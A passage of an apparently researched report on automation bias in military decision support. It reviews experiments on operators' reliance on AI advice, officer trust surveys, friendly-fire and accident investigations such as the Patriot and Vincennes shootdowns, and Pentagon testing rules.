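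The participants also did barely better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would have produced 2.5. They had little reason to defend their first answers, so they may not have behaved like operators who have practised for months. Skill did seem to affect how often participants switched their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

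In their next experiment, Horowitz and Kahn found that the public performed this task substantially differently from the people who would do it in the military. They had previously argued that there was no reason to expect a difference.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

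Cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds analysed, and civilians in 9.0%. In a statistical model of only the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and AI background. The difference is large, but the cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes.

The result for correct advice is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected it in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that the cadets' training did not make them more willing to accept good advice. They say the analysis covers only easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the counts look too high for that. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the AI should have given advice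 in about 524 of these rounds, including those where it agreed with the cadet. The paper counts 516. Many of the apparent rejections were therefore probably cases in which the cadet was right, the AI agreed, and the cadet had no reason to change the answer.

A rough recalculation shows how much this could matter. If half of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, they switched to the right answer in 29 of 258. They had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so they would have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of those rounds and accepted the correction in about half. The same calculation for civilians, who had identified 52% correctly in practice, gives about 382 wrong first answers and 78 accepted corrections, or about 20%.

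By these figures, the cadets were better than the civilians at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. The estimate is crude because the timed rounds were harder than the practice rounds. But even if the cadets' unaided accuracy fell to 65%, they would have accepted about a third of the corrections, still more than the civilians did. Checking this would require the original round-by-round data.

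Cadets also responded to the adviser's description. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as having finished extensive testing and 4.6% when it wasn't, while civilians switched about equally often in both cases. It is encouraging that the cadets considered testing, but both advisers were equally accurate by design, so the cadets were responding to a label rather than to performance. An operator in the field would also need to notice when a fully tested system starts making errors.

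Training could explain the difference between cadets and civilians, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. West Point selects its cadets, and only 45% of those invited completed the survey, in return for a little course credit. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. A stronger test would randomly assign similar cadets to different courses and compare their decisions.

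The experiment also covers only one type of automation bias. It tests whether people follow a wrong suggestion, but not whether they miss a threat because the software gives no alert. In the earlier 1,000-track example, an operator who checked only the alerts would have missed the hostile track that the software failed to flag.

### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

The largest experiments with a military sample point towards too little reliance on AI. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross report them in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They built a replica of an AI system that supports targeting decisions and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

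Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The gap was especially clear for strikes that would cause high collateral damage. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

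Participants in these experiments did not approve whatever the computer recommended, which matters because many people assume that soldiers will. The lower approval rate doesn't show whether their decisions were better or worse. They were too suspicious of the AI if its information was as good as the human officers', but their caution was sensible if they had good reasons to think it was worse. They might also have trusted the human officers too much.

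The same problem affects the result for detailed information. The abstract describes "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations, as advocates of transparency hope for. Closing the gap between human and machine sources is weaker evidence of careful thought, because a detailed but false explanation could also make people more willing to approve a strike. To test this, researchers would need to include some bad recommendations with convincing explanations and see whether participants reject them.

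Participants in an experiment also know that nobody will die, which could make them less careful, although being watched by researchers could have the opposite effect. They are usually under no pressure from a commander who wants more targets, as a combat unit may be.

### Australian cadets and labelled video

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy to operate a simulated remote weapon. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and either used a mouse to shoot or held fire. Their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

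In the clips, actors played a person approaching or walking past friendly troops. The person wore civilian or military clothes and might carry a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and captions like those produced by object-recognition software. These labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others. Dobos and colleagues counted a decision as correct if it complied with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

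The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets were confident enough in what they saw to give the labels no significant weight. This seems plausible, because a "rifle" label adds little if the rifle is clearly visible. The cadets also couldn't answer the question in their orders from the label alone, since a civilian in that area might carry a weapon without hostile intent.

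The experiment could have missed a modest effect. The 81 cadets made 972 decisions. If each of the three types of label appeared in a third of them and about 80% of decisions were correct, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between two types would be about 6 percentage points. A label that caused 3 extra mistakes in every 100 decisions could easily go unnoticed, although it would matter a great deal in war.

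### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people different kinds of help and different chances to check it.

| Experiment | Help from the machine | How participants could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Guerlain | Ranked missiles | Compare the data with separate intelligence | Less accurate when the recommendation was wrong |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Friendly or enemy | Look at the aircraft's shape, sometimes with a key feature hidden | People with moderate AI background switched most |
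| Kahn and colleagues | Friendly or enemy | Look at the aircraft's shape | Cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Information for a strike decision | Read extra detail, when available | Fewer approvals than for human sources; extra detail closed the gap |
| Dobos and colleagues | Labels on objects | Watch the scene directly | No detectable effect |

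One possible explanation is that people rely on a machine more when checking it takes more effort. The Australian cadets could see the gun, while the Virginia students had to compare several missiles and remember an intelligence report. An air-defence operator's task is usually more like the students', because a radar track doesn't look like an airliner or a missile. The results of the video experiment might therefore not apply to a missile battery.

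The stakes could also explain some of the differences. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to rely on the AI when many civilians might die, whereas the American cadets were identifying aircraft, with no civilians described on the ground. But the experiments also differ in country, training and method, so readers can't tell from the table which difference matters most. Researchers could test this by giving the same crews the same aid and varying only how long a check takes or how much harm a mistake would cause.

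### Supervising several vehicles

An operator who can judge one recommendation well may still struggle to control ten vehicles. Chen and colleagues describe a 2014 review by Chen and Barnes (a different Chen) of research on controlling several robots. The review emphasised interface design, but its findings came from controlled laboratory settings and may not apply fully to more complicated ones.

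Vehicles often have to wait for the operator's attention, and a simple model shows how quickly the delays can grow. Suppose each drone works alone for an average of 4 minutes before it needs a decision, which takes the operator an average of 1 minute. If the requests were perfectly spaced, one operator could handle at most five drones without delays. In the table, both times instead vary randomly, following exponential distributions, and the operator takes requests in the order they arrive.

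| Drones per operator | Time the operator is busy | Average wait before attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 28 seconds |
| 5 | 80% | 75 seconds |
| 8 | 97% | 195 seconds |

With five drones, the operator is free a fifth of the time, yet a drone still waits 75 seconds on average for the operator. That delay could be fine for surveying a coastline, but it is too long if the operator has 30 seconds to veto an attack. Testers should therefore measure how long each vehicle waits as well as how busy its operator feels.

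Transparency can make these delays worse. If reading an explanation adds 15 seconds to each decision, the average wait with five drones rises from 75 to 115 seconds. The explanation may still be worthwhile if it prevents enough mistakes. But an experiment with one drone can't show that the same display will work with five, so researchers need to test it with the number of drones the force plans to assign each operator.

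Volume also matters for targeting software. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. One officer reviewing all 50 in a ten-hour shift without breaks would have 12 minutes for each. Experiments on individual strike decisions don't show whether the officer would still read the extra detail on the fiftieth target.

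### What officers say about trust

Surveys can reach senior officers who would rarely have time for a simulator experiment. Paul Lushenko, of the US Army War College, used conjoint experiments, which show respondents imaginary systems that differ in several ways at once. For example, a system might make its own decisions or only offer advice, and its oversight might be strict or weak. Researchers can then compare the answers to estimate how much each feature affects trust.

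The Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* explains that Lushenko varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced weapons, covering how forces use them, for what outcomes and with what oversight. In the Brookings Institution edition, Lushenko (2024) reports that service members questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a nearly equal opponent. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight.

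*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) examines AI that supports strategic decisions, such as those of senior commanders and governments. Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and again found that technical, operational and oversight considerations shaped their trust in AI. These publications may draw on some of the same officers, so their agreement is probably not independent confirmation.

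Lushenko's method improves on simply asking soldiers whether they trust AI. Modern War Institute notes that earlier research on the attitudes of Australian and Korean soldiers was more descriptive than experimental, so it cannot show what causes trust to rise or fall. Lushenko's surveys can show that a feature changed an officer's answer, but not whether that officer would notice a bad recommendation when tired.

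Younger soldiers seem to combine optimism with caution. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US cadets trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". The West Point cadets were similar. They were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting and beneficial, but also more likely to call it dangerous. Civilians tended to agree that AI was more accurate than humans, while cadets tended to disagree.

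### Stated trust and observed reliance

The West Point experiment measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people. Cadets and civilians reported similar trust in AI, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. A force that used only the questionnaire would have missed this difference.

Part of the reason is that the questionnaire covered AI in general. Cadets were asked whether AI was exciting, sinister or useful in daily life, not whether the aircraft identifier was likely to be right. An operator can like AI and still reject a doubtful classification. Adding positive and negative answers together also hides differences between cadets, because one who finds AI both useful and dangerous may get the same score as one with no strong opinion.

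More specific questions would help, but even an honest answer about willingness to use a weapon can mean several things. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can endorse systems they do not trust. An officer might approve one because troops would otherwise be undefended, or because a superior expects it.

Calibrated trust concerns how operators' reliance on a system changes with the conditions. In a hypothetical example, a system is right 95% of the time in normal conditions and 60% of the time under jamming, while each operator is right 75% of the time without the system. The operators face both conditions equally often and, within each condition, choose at random which advice to follow.

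| Operator | Follows advice in normal conditions | Follows advice under jamming | Average reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 80% | 80% | 80% | 77% |
| Beth | 100% | 60% | 80% | 81% |
| Carlos | 100% | 0% | 50% | 85% |

Ahmed and Beth could both truthfully report following the system about 80% of the time, but Beth makes better decisions because she relies on it less when it is less accurate. Carlos would report the lowest average reliance but performs best. If his commander treated his low reliance as a lack of trust and told him to follow more advice under jamming, his decisions would get worse.

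To measure calibration, testers need to record what the operator does in at least two conditions in which the system's accuracy differs. They should also record the operator's first answer before showing the advice, as the aircraft experiments did. Otherwise they can't tell whether an operator who agrees with the machine changed their mind or had already reached the same answer. Even then, an operator who keeps their first answer might be confident in it rather than distrustful of the machine, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

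Chen and colleagues report that researchers have also tried to measure trust through heart-rate variability and brain activity. Testers can record these signals without making operators stop work to fill in a form. But a fast heartbeat could come from fear of the enemy rather than distrust of the system, so testers would still have to compare the signals with the operator's decisions.

Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people distrusted a system more after it had failed, even if it was normally very reliable. Sometimes this is an overreaction. If a system makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions, seeing that mistake should barely change an operator's behaviour. But if the mistake reveals that a cheap decoy fools the system every time, the operator should stop trusting it around decoys. An apology or explanation that restored trust without fixing the fault would make the crew less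 safe.

### How far the experiments support training and transparency

The West Point results support the reviewers' advice to train operators. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that a course should teach operators how engineers tested the system and what the tests left out. The curve in Horowitz and Kahn's results is a reason to go beyond a brief introduction and check what operators have understood.

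*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, recommends qualification standards for users' understanding. It also describes how interfaces in Airbus and Boeing aircraft contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. A force therefore can't assume that training will make up for a misleading display.

The evidence for transparency is less consistent. More information closed the gap between human and machine sources in the Israeli experiments, but Romeo and Conti, in a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, caution that explanations can make misplaced trust more likely when they are too simple or demand too much mental effort, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs encourage users to question the output and verify it independently.

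Independent checks may matter even more with language models. Kahn and colleagues note that today's AI often fails by producing plausible but false outputs rather than obvious errors. In the aircraft experiments, the adviser only suggested whether an aircraft was a friend or an enemy. A language model could also give fluent reasons for a wrong answer and respond to an operator's objections, so cadets who rejected a bare suggestion might accept one backed by an argument.

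Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students, cadets or members of the public, and the Israeli personnel used a replica. Cadets are likely to become officers, but they haven't spent years watching a system that almost never fails. Bainbridge's warning is about that long experience, which a 12-minute survey or a dozen video clips cannot reproduce. Researchers could get closer by hiding a few simulated errors in experienced crews' normal training over several months, then measuring how many the crews catch as the system's good record grows.

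## Accident and combat investigations

Investigators study real weapons, trained crews and the fear of being killed by an incoming missile, all of which experiments leave out. The most instructive case is the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within two weeks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. A British board of inquiry, a Pentagon advisory panel and a psychologist who had warned the Army about Patriot years earlier examined what went wrong.

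### The Tornado

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than the particular threat from Iraq, and were broad enough to include a descending Tornado.

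The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, and the board counted this as a contributory factor. But loading the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled every mode.

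The crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. They launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The Patriot crew were fully trained, but they had been taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile, so the crew needed to know how likely a missile was in that area, and their training had not taught them this.

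The board made 12 recommendations. The published ones mostly concern the Tornado's IFF and airspace planning, and leave changes to Patriot to the Americans. The commander who reviewed the findings added two measures, an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

Sharkey blames both shootdowns on the short time operators had to veto an attack. That explanation fits the British account of the Tornado shootdown poorly. In that account, the crew made the final decision to launch but relied on a wrong label, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the aircraft.

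### The F/A-18

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of the F/A-18 shootdown. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and took part in the Army's human factors study after the shootdowns. He writes that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at each target before firing. They left the batteries' computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

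Patriot then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce such "ghost tracks".

The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its interceptor switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and hit the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

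The standby procedure was supposed to give people more control, but it turned an ordinary order to prepare into an order to fire. A short rehearsal might have exposed the problem, so a force would be wise to test changes to procedures as well as to the weapon.

Hawley says both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The Army's board criticised the training for relying on "rote drills" instead of critical thinking. It also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and a clear case of hindsight bias, because the board already knew the track was false.

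The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They did not fire again during the campaign. The restriction prevented further mistakes, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so it was lucky that Iraq fired no more of them.

### How Patriot crews came to trust the system

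Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and commanders in a nuclear war would accept a high risk of error. Patriot operates in much busier airspace. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because crews could not engage ballistic missiles fast enough without it. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was confident in the system after the war. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper about the dangers. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

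The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. Hawley, like Bainbridge, thinks people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and he is no longer sure what training for it would be adequate.

The Defense Science Board (2005) was more hopeful. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to Iraq, and it recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for better links between air-defence systems and a repair of the encrypted IFF mode. The panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed this mode after it performed badly in many exercises before the war.

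These views are partly compatible, but without an independent source of information, a crew with an extra button would still see the same symbol and have the same minute to decide. By 2017 the Army was teaching trainees to query the system's classifications, but Hawley says that the courses were not substantially longer and that soldiers still left their posts before becoming truly proficient.

### Patriot's error rate

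Ding puts Patriot's error rate in 2003 at 25%, or three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, and Hawley puts it at 18%, or two in 11. The difference seems to be an incident in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to it. The battery did not fire, so Hawley's figure is better for judging Patriot's decisions to shoot.

Patriot looks very dangerous by both measures, but less so when its shootdowns of friendly aircraft are compared with the number of coalition sorties, which the Defense Science Board put at about 41,000. That is about one shootdown for every 20,500 sorties. Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board's panel judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

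Even a low error rate per sortie can make a large share of shots mistaken when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles, as in the earlier example with 1,000 tracks. The panel thought that about 60 Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were 2 million observations, one in a million ended in a shootdown. A trial with 10,000 ordinary observations would then have a 99% chance of producing no shootdown. Testers therefore need to create the dangerous combinations deliberately, for instance by flying an aircraft with a failed IFF towards a battery that has lost its data link.

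### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military flights. The Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to establish that the aircraft was climbing throughout. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so the crew had to. One operator picked up an IFF code that intelligence reports associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had aimed the IFF query at the airport and had to move it by hand to follow a departing aircraft, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

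The captain learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he fired, and had less than a minute for the final decision. Officers told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. One officer recalled seeing it at 7,800 feet around the time of launch, when the ship's system recorded it at about 12,000 feet and climbing. Another officer had called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain had raised his hand to acknowledge him.

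There are at least three explanations for the false reports of a descent, each with a different remedy:

- Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress misread evidence to fit the attack they expect. Realistic training might reduce this.
- Aegis had changed the airliner's track number, and its old number soon referred to a US aircraft far away. Ding cites a reconstruction in which crew members asked about the old number and got that aircraft's altitude. An alert about the change could have prevented the mix-up.
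- The crew may have read the falling distance to the aircraft as its altitude, another possibility Ding raises. An arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing would have helped.

Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the Aegis project, told Ding that in the 1970s he had argued for displaying an aircraft's rate of climb. Without such a display, operators had to mentally compare altitudes from different moments. But it would not have helped anyone who had selected the wrong aircraft, since it would have correctly shown that aircraft descending.

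The crew was also poorly organised. The captain had moved his best air-defence officer to a new position and replaced him with an inexperienced one who had qualified through on-the-job training. In the final two minutes the replacement repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, while another operator asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles. The senior officer passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the altitude on the console in front of him.

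Two reviewers disagreed about the importance of the last report of a descent. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it may have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive. Crowe still recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens and making vital information easier to pick out. Crist suggested measuring the effects of stress in battle simulations. The defence secretary promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, and nobody was disciplined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

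Another American ship, USS Sides, was tracking the same airliner, and several of the ship's crew saw the airliner climbing. The ship's captain decided that it was no threat. This suggests that a crew could interpret the data correctly, but the Sides had an easier decision because the airliner's course did not threaten the ship.

### USS John S. McCain and USS Gettysburg

The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died. Although no weapon was involved, the case shows how a tired crew can make serious mistakes with a confusing interface.

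Ding writes that the captain switched the computerised steering system to backup mode about an hour before the collision. This removed built-in safeguards and let crew members at different stations take control, and they lost track of who was controlling which propeller. They had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, so they could not feel the position of the controls. The display was so crowded that they ignored its alerts.

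The crew had too little training on the system, and its manuals were poor. The captain had become used to backup mode partly because he could not understand some of the automatic functions during sea trials. He seems to have relied on the automation too little, and his preference for manual control made the ship less safe.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, as quoted by Ding, concluded that the touch-screen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". The Navy then surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In 2019 the Navy announced it would add physical throttles and simplify the touch screens.

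USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship had been defending against Houthi missiles and drones, and its crew mistook the jet for an enemy missile. In its investigation, published a year later, the Navy emphasized insufficient joint training with the carrier group, weak challenge to the captain's decision and poor cohesion across the group.

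Those findings mainly concern people, but more joint training might also have revealed problems with the ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft. The lack of challenge resembles the Vincennes case, in which a doubtful report reached the captain without an effective check. A useful requirement would specify who must challenge a decision to fire and give that person a separate source of information.

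### How far automation mattered

| Case | Automation | Crew and procedure | Faulty equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Major: broad criteria produced a wrong label | Training to fire early; poor communications | Tornado's IFF |
| F/A-18 | Major: false track and automatic launch | Misunderstood order under a new procedure | Radar interference |
| Vincennes | Minor: accurate data, but a poor display | Major: officers accepted false reports | None established |
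| McCain | Indirect: captain avoided functions he did not understand | Fatigue, little training, confusion over control | None established |
| Gettysburg | Unclear | Major: little joint training, weak challenge | Unclear |

Only the Tornado shootdown closely resembles the automation bias that researchers study in the laboratory. On the Vincennes, crew members acted on reports that contradicted the correct altitude on the screen. Training crews to trust automation less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped on the Vincennes.

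### Drone crashes

In a 2004 study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Kevin Williams classified Army, Navy and Air Force drone accidents by cause. Human factors played a part in 21% to 68% of them, depending on the type of drone. For most types, electromechanical failure was a more frequent cause than human error. Williams concluded that many of the accidents could have been foreseen by analyzing the drones' interfaces and operating procedures.

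Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues examined 221 American military drone mishaps from fiscal years 1994 to 2003. About 60% involved human factors in operations. Skill errors were more common in the Air Force, where problems with instruments and automation also played a larger part, while rule violations were more common in the Army. A single training course for all three services would therefore probably miss some of their main problems.

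Both studies measure human error as a share of crashes, not per flight or flight hour, so neither shows how risky a flight was. That share can rise simply because equipment has become more reliable. Suppose people cause 40 of 100 crashes and mechanical faults cause the other 60. If engineers halve the number of mechanical crashes, people will cause 40 of 70 crashes, or 57%, without performing any worse.

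These studies are also old, and many drones now land themselves. The studies can help designers choose better controls, and Ding cites drone crashes caused by buttons that looked too much alike. But a crash usually means a lost aircraft, so the figures are of little use for estimating how often operators attack the wrong target.

### The school in Minab

During the 2026 war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base in Minab. NDTV reports that the strike killed an estimated 120 children and that the Pentagon announced an investigation.

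The role of AI is much less certain. The US military used AI tools in its Iran operations, including some from Anthropic, and Military Times linked the strike to the debate over AI targeting in its coverage of September's congressional hearing. Neither fact establishes that software proposed the school as a target or influenced the people who approved the strike. NDTV's June article includes no finding on this.

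A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". Even if this is true, software could have supplied information that led a person to choose the building. AI may also have played no part, since people using an old map can mistake a school for part of a neighbouring base.

To settle this, investigators would need to find out where the target's location came from, how old the data was, whether software ranked or recommended the target, and how long people spent checking it. Some targeting experts hope automation could help prevent such mistakes, for example by comparing targets with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. Nobody has shown that such a check would have prevented this strike.

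### What investigations miss

These inquiries are especially useful because they can trace a mistake from one person or machine to the next. No questionnaire would have revealed that "ready" could mean "fire". Near misses are harder to study, and Hawley had only anecdotes about Patriot's near misses in 1991. A force that recorded near misses systematically could learn what successful crews did differently.

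Early accounts can be badly wrong. Crowe first told the public that Iran Air 655 was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the investigation contradicted him on all three points. Crowe then reviewed the investigation and concluded that Iran bore the principal responsibility. His conclusion might be right, but a more independent reviewer would have been better.

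Secrecy is another problem, since the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. Even the board's panel, which had access to secret briefings, said there was often too little data to determine the exact causes.

Warnings written before an accident are less vulnerable to hindsight bias. Examples include Hawley's 1992 paper and a report on Aegis testing by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office). The office published the report three weeks after the Vincennes shootdown but had finished its interviews months earlier. According to Ding, the report found that crews could often guess when and from where a test threat would appear. Such warnings still need some caution, because people forget the ones that didn't come true.

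### Operator error or design fault?

Blame often falls on the crew. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described the leaked findings on the Vincennes as blaming the crew. The Navy dismissed the McCain's top officers, but the people responsible for developing the ship's software were not held to account.

Ding argues that this hides the decisions that set crews up to fail. In what he calls the "waterfall" model, the military fixes a system's requirements, contractors build it, and operators try it near the end, when changes are expensive. He notes that the Vincennes investigation refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. He adds that boards of inquiry usually consist of military operators, who prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials.

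Ding's clearest example is the Patriot system's failure to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia in 1991. A software timing error grew the longer the computer ran without a restart, so more vigilance at the console would have made little difference. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

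ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and recommends certification before the government awards a contract.

Earlier certification is a good idea, but the cases do not support such a sharp division. The Army shortened Patriot training after fielding the system, and commanders introduced the standby procedure during a war. On the Vincennes, an officer had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but did not look at it. A better display would have made his mistake less likely, but checking was still part of his job.

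Ding's evidence also has a gap. His three accidents all involved waterfall development, but the US military has developed most of its software that way, including systems with no serious accident. His contrasting case is airlift-planning software that an Air Force team built with frequent user feedback. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the team fixed an outage within 12 hours. This is encouraging, but the evacuation was one 17-day operation and the software did not control weapons. Ding acknowledges both limits.

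Investigators could test the competing explanations by replaying an accident with other crews. Suppose 20 comparable crews see the Vincennes's data on the original display, and 12 wrongly report that the airliner is descending. If only 3 of another 20 do so with an improved display, the design clearly mattered, and punishing one officer would do little to prevent the next accident. If only one of the first 20 crews makes the mistake, investigators should look harder at that ship's training, staffing and leadership. The crews would know they were not under threat, so the test would probably underestimate how often people make the mistake in combat.

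## Field trials, operational tests and audits of training

Accident investigators work backwards from a failure, while testers try to cause it first, where it won't kill anyone. To find out whether a crew can stop a wrong engagement, testers need the actual system, ordinary operators and a convincing system error.

That combination seems to be rare. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) write in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that many designs assume a person will correct the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check this assumption effectively. Testers also often ignore the opposite problem, a person overruling a machine that was right. The paper summarises a conference session in Seoul and contains no experimental data, so it is evidence of what specialists think about current practice.

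### Testing the operator and the system together

Helmer and colleagues point out that software with 95% reliability can be worse in use than software with 90%, if operators find its mistakes harder to fix. Invented figures show how:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Software outputs that are correct | 95% | 90% |
| Software errors the operator corrects | 20% | 70% |
| Correct outputs the operator wrongly overrules | 2% | 2% |
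| Final decisions that are wrong | 5.9% | 4.8% |

System A would do better in a test of the software alone. In both systems, more than a quarter of the wrong decisions come from operators overruling correct outputs, and a test that counted only corrected errors would not count these.

The main official rules for such tests are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, the trials that judge whether a weapon works in realistic use. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. They must also evaluate whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. These evaluations address operator proficiency much more directly than the training certificate in the US directive does. The manual sets no pass mark, so each programme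 must choose its own.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. The Department of Defense plans to add these when test procedures mature. Until then, the manual has no tailored procedure for crew testing of a language model that recommends targets.

The Pentagon has separate guidebooks for earlier tests, during development. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) is one, and a second covers autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025).

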